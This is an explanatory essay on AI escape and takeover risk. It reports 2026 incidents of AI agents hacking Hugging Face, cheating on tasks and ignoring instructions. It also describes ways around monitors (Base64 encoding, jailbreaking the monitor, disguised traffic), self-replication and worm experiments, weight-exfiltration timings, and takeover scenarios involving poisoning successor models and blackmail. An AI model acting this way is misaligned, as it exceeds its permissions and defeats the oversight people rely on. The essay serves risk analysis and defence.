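None of these cases gives a general rate of disobedience. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, while AISI's figure is about 1 in 12, and the two counted different things under different conditions. Gray Swan, the security company behind the prompt injection benchmark, at least puts different models through the same tests. In early December it published rates of cheating across 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*:

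| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI had the worst incident, but five months later it had the best result. It says it has since rewarded its models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, which may have helped. One developer's model cheats in fewer than 1 run in 100 and another's in more than half, so much of this behaviour must depend on developers' choices.

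Cheating on a task is very different from breaking into a company, so the table doesn't predict break-ins. But OpenAI ran roughly 20,000 agents at once in July, and if 0.8% of that many agents cheated, that would be about 160 agents, more than were using the message board six hours after its first message.

### Accident, obedience or disobedience

Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. The models' instructions about the internet were wrong, and the models believed them. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. This explanation is convincing for most of the time in most of the runs, but less so for Opus 4.7, which continued in all four runs after recognising that its target was real.

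Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls what happened at AISI "genie behavior". A genie grants the wish as worded and ignores what the wisher would obviously object to. On this view, the agents did what they were told, and the fault lies in asking for a result without ruling out terrible ways of getting it. AISI gives a similar explanation, that the agents used deception as a way to finish the exercise.

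The genie comparison fits the agents at Hugging Face less well. They were instructed to use only a particular flaw and warned that they would fail if they got the answer any other way. Some remarked that the user had authorised an attack on the test's target but not on Hugging Face. Others gave up their own tasks to help strangers, which nobody had asked them to do on any reading of the instructions. These agents were disobedient in the sense used here but hardly malicious, since they were mostly trying to pass a test.

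The break-in was real. Hugging Face had reported it five days before OpenAI's announcement, and before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. Some people suspected a publicity stunt. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, Marcus Hutchins, a well-known security researcher, called the announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", which may be a fair description.

These readings suggest different remedies. Closing the connections would be enough if the tests were at fault, while better instructions would help if the instructions were. OpenAI's hundredfold drop shows that better instructions can help a lot, but its agents also got past closed connections and ignored a clear instruction. The researchers in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warn that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become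 more capable. Cotra, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one we get.

Legal liability may depend on the same question. Hutchins pointed out that hacking is normally a crime only if someone does it knowingly, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack anyone. Separately, since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, as relayed by Reuters, that the Commission planned to formally investigate both companies, perhaps within the month.

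Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Act would not apply during testing, when nearly all of these break-ins happened.

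## Whether an escaped AI could keep running

In all the 2026 incidents, the models stayed on computers that their developers controlled. The agents sent commands to other people's machines, but the developer could have ended each attack by stopping the model. People also use the word "escape" for two situations that would be harder to end.

| Kind of escape | What it needs | How people could end it |
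|---|---|---|
| **Remote agent**: acts on outside computers while its model stays on the company's servers | A route to the internet | Stop the runs, then clean up the machines it broke into |
| **Hidden internal deployment**: agents run inside the company without anyone knowing | Permissions or stolen credentials to start jobs, and a gap in monitoring | Find and stop the jobs, using logs the agents have not altered |
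| **Escaped copy**: the weights run on computers outside the company's control | The weights, suitable chips, and a way to pay for or steal computing time | Find and shut down every copy |

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were remote agents. The programs they ran on the company's machines could not plan anything without the model, which was still running at OpenAI. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview with one of the investigators, the host quotes Hugging Face's description of a "self-respawning fleet" on 11 of its machines. Deleting individual programs would not have stopped the fleet, so the company wiped one of its main clusters and rebuilt it.

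### Hiding inside the company

METR's study of AI companies' internal agents, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, is the best evidence on hidden deployments. Four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about monitoring. METR found that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust. It also found that they could not have hidden a sizeable one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

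Agents' most likely motive for seeking more computing power was to finish their tasks, since they often work under a computing limit. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve a problem using GPT-3.5, an older model, but the account for it had run out of credit. Opus noted that the scorer checked only the answers, then found a free AI model online and used that instead. On one very hard programming task, it tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

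METR's David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as an evil Claude to study what opportunities such a model would have. He found that the usual way of starting long cloud jobs could give an agent enough unmonitored computing power to run about one copy of a frontier model. Changing one setting disguised an agent's traffic so that the monitors were much less likely to check it, a flaw that Anthropic fixed within a day. Simple jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, reliably worked against the AI monitor even when its instructions warned about them.

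Rein still expected Anthropic to catch a rogue Claude within days or at most weeks, because doing anything useful would take many actions. METR adds that monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they had also read Rein's notes. The best models at the time still had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, and a monitor could read that reasoning just as it could have read Rein's notes.

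The agents were also bad at stealth. Some encoded suspicious commands in Base64, a standard format that the monitoring models could read. Rein wrote 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting around Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. The test was small, but the models only had to recognize good strategies, which should be easier than inventing them.

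METR let companies withdraw without public notice and remove private information. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor very relevant. Only Anthropic had a tester working inside the company, so there is less evidence about opportunity for the other three companies. METR expected hidden deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and it tentatively planned to repeat the study in late 2026.

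### How far the July incident went

Ajeya Cotra, who helped lead the METR study before investigating the July incident, thinks the agents' motives in July were significantly closer to those needed for an AI takeover than anything seen six months earlier. In the earlier cases, a single agent typically cheated for minutes or hours. In July, large groups pursued projects for days, sought general resources such as better internet access, and sometimes gave up their own chances to help the others. Cotra has also written that, compared with the earlier cheating, the incident felt more than halfway to a full takeover.

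That is a judgement about how the agents behaved, and it doesn't mean that a takeover is more than 50% likely. Cotra's forecast in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview is easier to test. If agents cannot already set up a covert, lasting deployment inside an AI company, Cotra thinks they quite likely will be able to within six months, by early 2027, unless security improves dramatically.

Cotra described how such a deployment might grow into a takeover. Perhaps 100 to 10,000 agents get a foothold on a small part of the company's computers. Each time the company trains a new model, the agents recruit it by sending it instructions or poisoning its training data. They also mislead the AI tools that staff would use to investigate. As the company hands more of its research to its models, the hidden group gains influence without having to seize it. Governments and armies also come to depend on the same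 models.

The agents in July did not manage the first step. During the period Cotra studied, they apparently lacked the permissions to start new agents with their own budgets. They also made little effort to hide from people. The later group that attacked OpenAI's own network was so conspicuous that security staff soon shut it down.

Cotra thinks the agents' lack of stealth may have been an accident. If the paper that led them to expect an automatic grader had described human reviewers instead, the agents might have monitored the staff's Slack messages and hidden their activity better. This is plausible because the same models can predict people well in conversation. But METR had found in the spring that agents made obvious mistakes when they tried to hide, and Irregular's later tests showed little improvement in evasion.

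Patel, the interviewer, found the basic story very concerning but doubted that it would happen soon. Patel expects AI systems to take over AI research in earnest in the 2030s, and superintelligence to be perhaps five to ten years away. Cotra replied that more time would give people more chances to notice a hidden deployment, but would not guarantee that they would notice it.

Claims about how close the agents came to a takeover are hard to assess because nobody can measure everything a takeover would require. The agents showed ambition and cooperation, but they would also need to stay hidden, survive an investigation and gain control of the next model. There is much less evidence that they can do these things.

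### Getting a copy out

To run its model elsewhere, an agent must first get access to the weights. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve such access as of May 2026. An agent there would have to deceive a second person or find a flaw that let it bypass the rule. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and 80,000 Hours knew of none at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek.

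The agent must then send out a very large file. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The transfer time is the number of bits divided by the outgoing rate. The last column gives the same calculation for 119 gigabytes, the size of a downloadable model that agents copied between servers in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026).

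| Outgoing rate (bits per second) | 2 terabytes | 119 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 18.5 days | 26 hours |
| 100 million | 44 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 1 billion | 4.4 hours | 16 minutes |
| 10 billion | 27 minutes | 1.6 minutes |

Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. At the slowest rate, a typical company would notice before the larger transfer finished, so limits on outgoing data can help. At a billion bits per second, the transfer would finish the same day. The agent could shorten it by using several connections or by storing the weights less precisely, though lower precision would somewhat reduce the model's quality.

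Cotra points out that agents might not need to move their own weights. They could install a free model on outside computers and instruct it to help the agents still inside the company. The free model would be less capable, but no security measure protecting the company's weights would prevent this.

### Chips and money

The escaped copy needs computers with enough suitable chips. The 119-gigabyte model runs on two H100s, powerful Nvidia chips that together cost $5–8 an hour to rent. Two smaller models in the same tests need only one A100, an older chip that rents for $1–2 an hour, and could also fit on a top consumer graphics card. The largest private models may need far more hardware, so a stolen copy could run in fewer places.

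The computing an escaped AI would need seems cheap if the AI can earn money. In one METR test, Claude Opus 4.7 was given $5,000, four days and internet access and told to make as much money as possible, but it made nothing in any of four runs. Still, $5,000 would have rented an A100 for three to seven months, so an escaped copy of a small model could run for months on stolen money without earning any.

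As AI improves, an escaped AI could find it easier or harder to pay for its own computing. *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) reports Patel's estimate that an H100 able to run a human-level software engineer should rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times its current price. An AI that good could earn enough to rent its chips at today's prices, but if everyone had one, it would have to compete for much more expensive chips. Owners would probably also watch those chips more carefully. An escaped AI that couldn't pay would have to steal computing time, and the newest experiments test whether AI systems can do that.

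### Tests of self-replication

*Self-replication*, in these tests, means that an AI agent sets up a working copy of an AI system on another computer without human help. In 2025, RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks from AISI, divided this into four parts: obtaining resources, copying out the weights, getting the copy running, and keeping it running for a long time. The five models it tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, but they succeeded at many of the parts and were improving quickly. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks with ten tries at each. Completing the parts separately is easier than completing them in sequence, because one failure can end a real attempt.

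Air and colleagues, at the research organisation Palisade, tested the whole sequence in May 2026. Each agent had to break into a web server, find a password, copy over a model and the program that runs it as an agent, and get the copy answering questions. The Qwen models, which anyone can download, copied their own weights. Claude and GPT agents could not access their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

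| Model | Released | Got a working copy running |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | | 33% |

These rates exclude runs in which the model refused. The larger Qwen model refused 77 of 124 times, so its success rate across all runs was only 7%. But refusals offer little protection when a model is downloadable, because anyone who downloads it can train it not to refuse.

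In another test, a single prompt started Qwen3.6-27B on a computer in Canada. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, the model copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India, using a different flaw each time. The copies could have continued, but the researchers stopped the experiment.

This was much easier than escaping onto the real internet. Each server had one planted flaw, no active defences and a login password stored where the agent could find it. The agent also knew which server to attack. A security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* knew of no malware that had been made to spread this way in the wild with a locally run language model. Air and colleagues think the main difficulty would probably be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable chips.

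Estimates of how far an escaped AI could spread depend heavily on how often its attempts to copy itself succeed. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a public simulator in which Palisade extrapolates from its tests to the real world. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, so if every copy made another once an hour, one would become 4,096 in twelve hours. But the success rate in some later steps of the tests was only 6%. At that rate, a copy would have to attack about 17 suitable servers, on average, to make another.

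An experiment from June 2026 got around part of the chip problem. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a *worm*, which is malware that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine, in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026). Ordinary worms carry a fixed list of attacks, so people can stop them by fixing the flaws those attacks exploit. This one used a downloadable language model to work out a different attack for each target. It installed another copy of the model on infected machines with a good enough chip. Infected machines without one, including small internet-connected devices, sent requests to those copies.

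The researchers released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, all with common flaws, and let it run for seven days. It spread to 20.4 machines on average, or 61.8% of the network. It also read published warnings and used them to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training ended. Clark multiplies the success rates for finding a flaw (about 80%), exploiting it (53%) and copying the worm (88%) to get about 37% for a full attack. If one copy failed to infect a machine, others could try again. At 37%, at least one of two independent attempts would succeed about 60% of the time.

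The worm ran on stolen computing power and had no central server that defenders could switch off. But it depended on software its designers had written to make up for the model's weaknesses. They also deliberately left out ways of hiding, and no human defenders were trying to remove it. So the experiment is good evidence that a fairly small AI can spread through a neglected network, but not that it could survive people determined to remove it.

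Most of these tests measured whether models could replicate themselves, not whether they were inclined to. In its tests up to 2025, AISI saw no models spontaneously try to self-replicate, even as the measured success rate rose from 5% to 60% in two years. Models have tried under special conditions. In one experiment that Air and colleagues cite, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its weights in 35–80% of trials after training on documents that said it would be retrained to obey harmful requests.

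An ordinary job might also give an agent a reason to copy itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an agent has to keep a service available while an automatic process repeatedly shuts parts of it down. Extra copies would help with that job even if the agent had no interest in its own survival.

Developers have given self-replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic once listed it among the abilities that would require stronger safeguards, but removed it from that list in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release. Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using agents to automate known attacks than about AI escaping human control. Criminals would not have to wait for an AI to disobey, and could choose a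 small model that runs almost anywhere.

### Stopping a copy that has spread

Once copies are running on many computers, people have to find all of them, because any copy they miss could start the spread again. Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. For the costly cases, Gruetzemacher recommends containing the AI and neutralising the threat, with automatic circuit breakers for accidents. For the impossible cases, Gruetzemacher recommends investing beforehand to leave the AI fewer things it can attack.

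The global options for stopping an escaped AI are bad. Vermeer considered three in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a 2025 paper for the research organisation RAND. One was to detonate a nuclear weapon high above the ground to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), this could provoke nuclear retaliation. It would also damage equipment that people need to survive, and any copy of the AI on shielded or distant computers might keep running.

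Completely shutting down the internet to stop an escaped AI would be nearly impossible because it has no central switch, and an attempt could devastate the economy. Cutting connections would slow the AI's spread and separate its copies, but would not delete them. People would still have to clean the infected machines, without the networks they normally use to coordinate and send out fixes.

The remaining option was to use other AI tools against the rogue one. 112.ua's *How to Stop a Rampant AI* describes one version as a hunter-killer AI. It would do less immediate damage than the other two options, but would have to break into large numbers of other people's computers and stay under control while doing so. If it failed, there would be two AI systems to remove. Deep News reports that the RAND study found none of the three options reliable.

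Governments might also not know what they were fighting. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants played senior US security officials advising the president. They found they needed to establish who or what was behind the attack before deciding on an international response. An electromagnetic pulse would be an especially bad response if the attackers turned out to be criminals.

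The difficulty of recovery is a strong reason to protect the weights in the first place, as *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends. By contrast, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an Asterisk debate with Cotra from before the July incident, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks we should assume that every model will be able to escape and copy itself, and that safety should not depend on this being hard. He reasons that if weak models spread first, people can improve their defences as the models get stronger, whereas nobody will have had any practice if a barrier holds for years and then fails with a very strong model.

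Narayanan's approach suits defense against escaped copies of downloadable models, which defenders everywhere can study and are usually less capable than the best private models. It would help much less against a hidden deployment inside an AI company. Agents in such a deployment would run on the newest models before anyone outside had seen them, and practice against older models might not be enough.

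## From control of computers to mass harm

An AI running on ten thousand hacked computers would be a serious problem, but it would not yet have killed anyone. Accounts of AI catastrophe often give little detail about how it would go from there to causing mass harm. Years of attacks on the computers behind power stations, hospitals and businesses provide some evidence of how much harm this kind of access can do.

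### What the worst cyber incidents did

The NotPetya attack began in June 2017, when hackers sent out malware through the compromised update server of a tax program that about 90% of Ukrainian firms used. The malware was disguised as ransomware but destroyed files, and it spread through company networks around the world, partly by using a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier. Fortune (2018) quotes the White House calling the attack "the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history", and CyberScoop cites estimates that it cost up to $10 billion worldwide, roughly what the world economy produced in an hour that year.

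NotPetya also put patients at risk. Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals, lost the computer systems it used for surgery, heart care and radiology for about a week, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*.

The attack on Ukraine's power grid in December 2015 was smaller but more directly physical. The attackers took control of three distribution companies and opened the breakers at more than 50 substations, cutting off about 225,000 customers for several hours. CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) traces the groundwork to May 2014. Operators restored power by switching to manual control but had to run the grid under constraints for a long time afterwards, according to a summary by the law firm Hunton.

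The outage of July 2024 was an accident. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand.

None of these incidents came near a catastrophe, partly because people could manage without the computers for a while. When NotPetya knocked out the computers of Ukraine's electricity company, the company went on supplying power without them. Most of the damage was to data and software, which are usually easier to replace than heavy equipment. People also had time to finish repairs, since the hackers did not cause another blackout in Ukraine for a year.

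An AI attacker could watch engineers make repairs and attack again whenever they reconnected a system. It could also prepare many attacks at once, whereas the 2015 hackers spent at least six months on three companies. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through the British Zero Energy test cost $168 in computing. At that rate, 1,000 attacks would cost $168,000, though real power companies have human defenders and Zero Energy had none. Frightened operators might add to the damage by shutting down systems themselves. In 2021 the US company Colonial Pipeline shut down its whole fuel pipeline for several days to contain a ransomware attack.

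Extra copies of an attacker add nothing, however, once a power company has disconnected its network and its staff are working the breakers by hand. The harm from an attack therefore depends heavily on how many essential services people could still run by hand, and for how long. The past incidents are good evidence that societies can survive short attacks, but weak evidence about whether they could survive a long one that hits many countries at the same time.

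### Disrupting essential services

An attacker with access to the computers that run power, water, health care or finance can switch equipment off, give it dangerous settings or falsify records. Hospitals have generators and towns have some stored water, so to kill people on a mass scale, the attacker would have to make an outage outlast these supplies over an area too large for outsiders to help. That probably means breaking equipment that takes months to replace, or repeatedly undoing the repairs. An attack on banks would kill people only if it kept them from buying food or medicine for a long time, and banks keep older records they could restore.

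In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) expect governments to build AI cyber agents that could cause mass harm. A state can frighten its enemies by threatening their electricity, fuel and water, so its agents would be designed to attack those services. A small country might also want an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys its leadership, as a cheap substitute for nuclear weapons. If the country lost control of the agent, the agent would already have a harmful aim and the tools to pursue it.

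They describe an imaginary attack on an election to show how such an agent might plan. The agent steals the electoral commission's documents and learns that the commission prints its voter rolls a week before the vote. It then wipes the servers and backups eight days before the vote, the day before the commission would print the rolls.

Dubber and Lazar think that losing control of a single robotic weapon would be more like an industrial accident, because the weapon would soon run out of fuel and ammunition. A cyber agent has no such limit, and could spread copies around the world or split one model across many machines so that the rest kept running when defenders removed a few. They accept that a split model would be slow, but consider that an engineering problem. They answer the objection that defenders would notice such large files moving by citing thieves who have taken hundreds of gigabytes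 from big organisations without anyone noticing in time. They also doubt that a treaty would help, because a state can't show its exploits to inspectors without making them useless.

In mid-2025 Dubber and Lazar thought AI tools could handle every stage of a cyberattack except the last, in which the attacker decides for itself how to achieve its aim. The Zero Energy results suggest that this gap is now much smaller. Their argument that a persistent attacker could cause mass death is less convincing. Dubber and Lazar criticise other researchers for being vague about how a rogue AI would do large-scale damage, but they don't estimate how long the outages would last or how many people would die. They put the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, at the lower end of what counts as catastrophic, and no cyberattack has caused comparable harm.

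Still, an attack on essential services is the path that best fits the argument that security failures are a main route to catastrophe. The AI would have to break in unless the operators had given it control, and barriers that kept it out would prevent the harm whatever its goals.

### Reaching weapons or military command

Weapons can do far more damage than a power cut, but armed forces guard them more carefully. Dubber and Lazar point out that strategic weapons can have physical controls and human overrides. Nuclear-armed states have also publicly favoured keeping AI out of launch decisions.

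An AI with access to a military network might find it easier to deceive commanders than to fire weapons. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes a RAND study that considered this possibility. An AI could alter technical data or warning signals, or spread messages that convinced leaders they had to strike first. People would still have to believe the false information and act on it. In the false nuclear alarm of 1983, for example, the Soviet officer on duty judged the warning was wrong.

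An AI might cause a war without entering a military system. In RAND's exercise about rogue AI agents, participants first had to respond to a cyberattack by an unknown party that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and thought the United States might have to move first around Taiwan. They wanted China's help to lock down networks if a rogue AI was responsible, but they could not seek that help while treating China as the attacker.

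RAND's designers invented the attack and its death toll, so the exercise is not evidence that AI can carry out such an attack. But it illustrates how acting on a wrong guess about the attacker could do far more harm than the attack. Better security would help by giving commanders reliable data and investigators reliable logs, though it could not guarantee a sensible decision.

### Helping to make a pathogen

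Engineers can regain control of a hacked substation, but a contagious disease would keep spreading after people had found and deleted the AI that helped make it. An AI could therefore cause mass harm without controlling computers for long.

Access to computers might supply research data, money and perhaps control of some automated laboratory equipment. Someone would still have to obtain materials, do the laboratory work, check the result and release it. RAND's researchers concluded that an AI would need either human help or generally capable robots for these steps. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that nobody knows how quickly even a superintelligent system could develop new weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it would rely on simulations and use its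 first experiments to build faster laboratories. That could save a lot of time, but the AI would still have to do some experiments.

An AI could get human help without a breach, as in the earlier example of the unsuspecting biologist, so the strong version of the argument fails for this path. A breach would still increase the danger if it let someone steal a capable model and remove its safeguards, or gave an AI access to a laboratory's systems. Theft is probably the more immediate danger, since a person who wants to make a weapon can do the physical work and may already have a laboratory.

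### Gathering money, computing power and influence

AIs might also gather resources until people could no longer take them back. Holden Karnofsky argues in detail in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that this could happen even if the AIs were no more capable than humans.

Training a model takes much more computing than running it. In Karnofsky's example, training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 calculations, and running one copy takes 10^14 calculations per second. The computing used for training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, so the developer could instead run about 300 million copies for a year. That many copies would be over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

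The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and look for ways to run on fewer chips, so their number might grow into the billions. People could switch off the servers, so the AIs would need somewhere safe from shutdown. They might use promises, lies or blackmail to recruit human allies, who would rent property and servers for them. They might also exploit flaws in a company's servers so that they appeared to be working for the company while working for themselves. From there they could build weapons or take over other people's. Karnofsky compares this to a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. We would worry about them even though they could not touch anything here.

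The numbers are rough, but a tenth as many copies would still be 30 million. Whether AIs around the world would cooperate against people matters much more than the exact count. Karnofsky assumes they would and leaves the reasons for other essays. The July incident fits this assumption only partly, because the agents that cooperated ran on two models and were mostly trying to pass the same test.

Kraus thinks an AI trying to take over would have to defeat billions of people and perhaps billions of other capable AI agents. Karnofsky answers that a balance of power among AIs won't protect people if the AIs side with each other. They disagree mainly about how good alignment has to be to prevent widespread collusion, and Kraus thinks imperfect alignment might be enough.

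Kraus also expects people to notice the danger and respond. In the book's story, by contrast, a company does no real safety testing on an AI that can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, and intelligence agencies blame the AI's hacking on humans. In reality, by late 2026 developers were testing their models at length and the EU had a law covering them, so Kraus was right that the world would change along with the technology. But people can still miss what an AI is doing. OpenAI took about nine days to realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

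How much security matters on this path depends on how many AIs people have already built. If AIs work throughout the economy and operate robots and weapons, they may already have most of what they need, and a breach would mainly help them hide. If people have built very few, a single AI would first have to break into enough servers to copy itself. Karnofsky quotes Carl Shulman, who describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", because many computers would be available to run new copies. People who want to limit the number of powerful AIs therefore have a particularly strong reason to care about security.

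### Whether AI could kill everyone

The RAND study examined whether AI could cause human extinction, a narrower question than whether it could cause a catastrophe. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to human survival, and tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

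The researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people are too widely scattered for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to kill everyone. The researchers could not rule out extinction from an engineered pandemic. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, so an AI would also have to reach communities that had cut themselves off.

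The third scenario was deliberate global warming. A few hundred million tonnes of certain very powerful greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The researchers considered this a true extinction threat, but they were unsure how AI would be instrumental in it. An AI would have to arrange chemical production on a vast scale without anyone realising why.

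Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction, and that its attempt would fail if it lacked any of them. Computer security could do something about some of them:

| What the AI would need | How far security could help |
|---|---|
| The aim of killing everyone | Very little, except by keeping outsiders from giving it that aim |
| Control of the physical systems that create the threat | It could block unauthorised control, but not control that people had handed over |
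| The ability to persuade people and hide its actions | It could protect logs and reports, but could not stop people from being persuaded |
| The ability to continue without human support | Hardly at all, since this depends on robots and industry |

If all four conditions are necessary, denying an AI control of the physical systems would be enough to prevent extinction. This seems to support the strong version of the argument, but only if the AI has to take that control without permission. The study also provides little reassurance about lesser catastrophes, such as a nuclear war that left survivors on every continent but was still among the worst events in history.

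The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies threats to human survival, objects that the study overlooks how much easier killing becomes once an AI is in control. The AI could order some people to kill others, or trick a small group into making weapons. It could also take its time, since people would probably not regain control. This objection is reasonable, but it assumes that the AI is already in control. By the definition used here, a lasting loss of human control would be a catastrophe even if the AI never killed anyone.

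### Needing people to keep the power on

An AI needs people to make its chips and maintain the power stations that supply its electricity. If a pandemic killed enough of these workers, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down", according to a passage from the RAND study quoted in The Sociable. Destroying the power grid could have the same effect sooner. Until robots could replace these workers, a disobedient AI that understood this and wanted to keep running would have good reason to gather resources quietly rather than attack essential services or release a pathogen.

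This is a strong objection to stories in which an AI escapes and kills everyone within days, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of mass harm. An AI could attack one region and continue to run on computers in another. It might not care whether it survived, or might misjudge the damage. NotPetya's makers seem to have underestimated how far their malware would spread, and it hit companies in Russia too. A person directing a stolen model might want destruction for its own sake. The objection will also weaken as robots take over more of the work of running power stations and factories.

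The strong version of the argument is less plausible if an AI still needs human workers, because breaking into the world's computers would not be enough. This dependence supports the weakest version, in which security only delays the AI. If an AI had to spend years building its own industry, people would have years to notice what it was doing, so delaying it could be very useful.

### Gaining power without hacking

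An AI may be able to become powerful without breaking into anything. It could earn money by doing useful work, persuade people to act for it, or receive authority from people who find it better at the job. Karnofsky expects companies to spread AIs through the economy because doing so is profitable, and thinks AIs might eventually operate military drones and aircraft as well. Dubber and Lazar cite other researchers who argue that people could gradually lose influence over the economy and government without a sudden leap in AI abilities or hostility from the AIs.

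If that is right, the strong version of the argument is false. Perfect security would not prevent a catastrophe in which every AI used only the permissions that people had given it. Companies and governments would also have to decide what they should never let AIs control, which is more a political question than a technical one.

The moderate claim, that a breach makes catastrophe worse or more likely, still holds. Earning money and persuading people are slow and leave traces. Money has to pass through somebody's accounts, and an ally can change sides or go to the police. A voter, shareholder or minister who has given an AI authority can also try to withdraw it. Hacking could remove these checks by letting an AI steal what it would otherwise have to earn, or alter the records that would have exposed it.

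The weakest version also holds, if people use the time that security gives them. Someone who believes that an AI is doing excellent work has no reason to take away its authority, and the AIs in Karnofsky's scenario would encourage this belief by faking the evidence from inside a company's servers. If the AIs could not get into those servers, people would have a better chance of seeing how much power the AIs were gaining while it could still be taken back.

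## How secure the computers around an AI can be made

Security helps only if the barriers hold, and in the 2026 incidents many did not. There is a good case that better barriers would have held. People create vulnerabilities by writing faulty code or choosing careless settings, so in principle they can avoid creating them. To contain one AI system, engineers have to secure only the machines it runs on and the services it can reach, which may not involve much software.

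### A proof about a small program

The earlier program set aside memory for a list of 100 numbers and then wrote to position 101. Its programmer could add a check, so that the program receives a position *n*, changes it to 100 if it is larger, and writes there. A tester can try thousands of values of *n*, but a proof covers all of them. If *n* is larger than 100, the program writes to position 100. Otherwise, it writes to position *n*, which is at most 100. Either way, the program never writes beyond the end of the list.

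The program still has a flaw, because if *n* is −5 it writes to the memory before the list. The proof was correct, but the programmer chose too weak a property. An attempt to prove that the position is always between 1 and 100 would have failed at the second case, since a number that is at most 100 can still be negative. Failed proofs often reveal bugs this way.

The proof also depends on the compiler, which turns the programmer's code into instructions for the chip, to translate the check correctly. It requires that nothing else changes *n* between the check and the write, and that the memory keeps the values the program stores in it.

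*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a tester's attack on a much larger verified program. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a file-compression program, in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than 1 gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The tester removed the proofs, so that Claude would not know the code was supposed to be correct, and had Claude attack it over a weekend. After 105 million trial inputs, Claude had found no memory flaws in the verified code.

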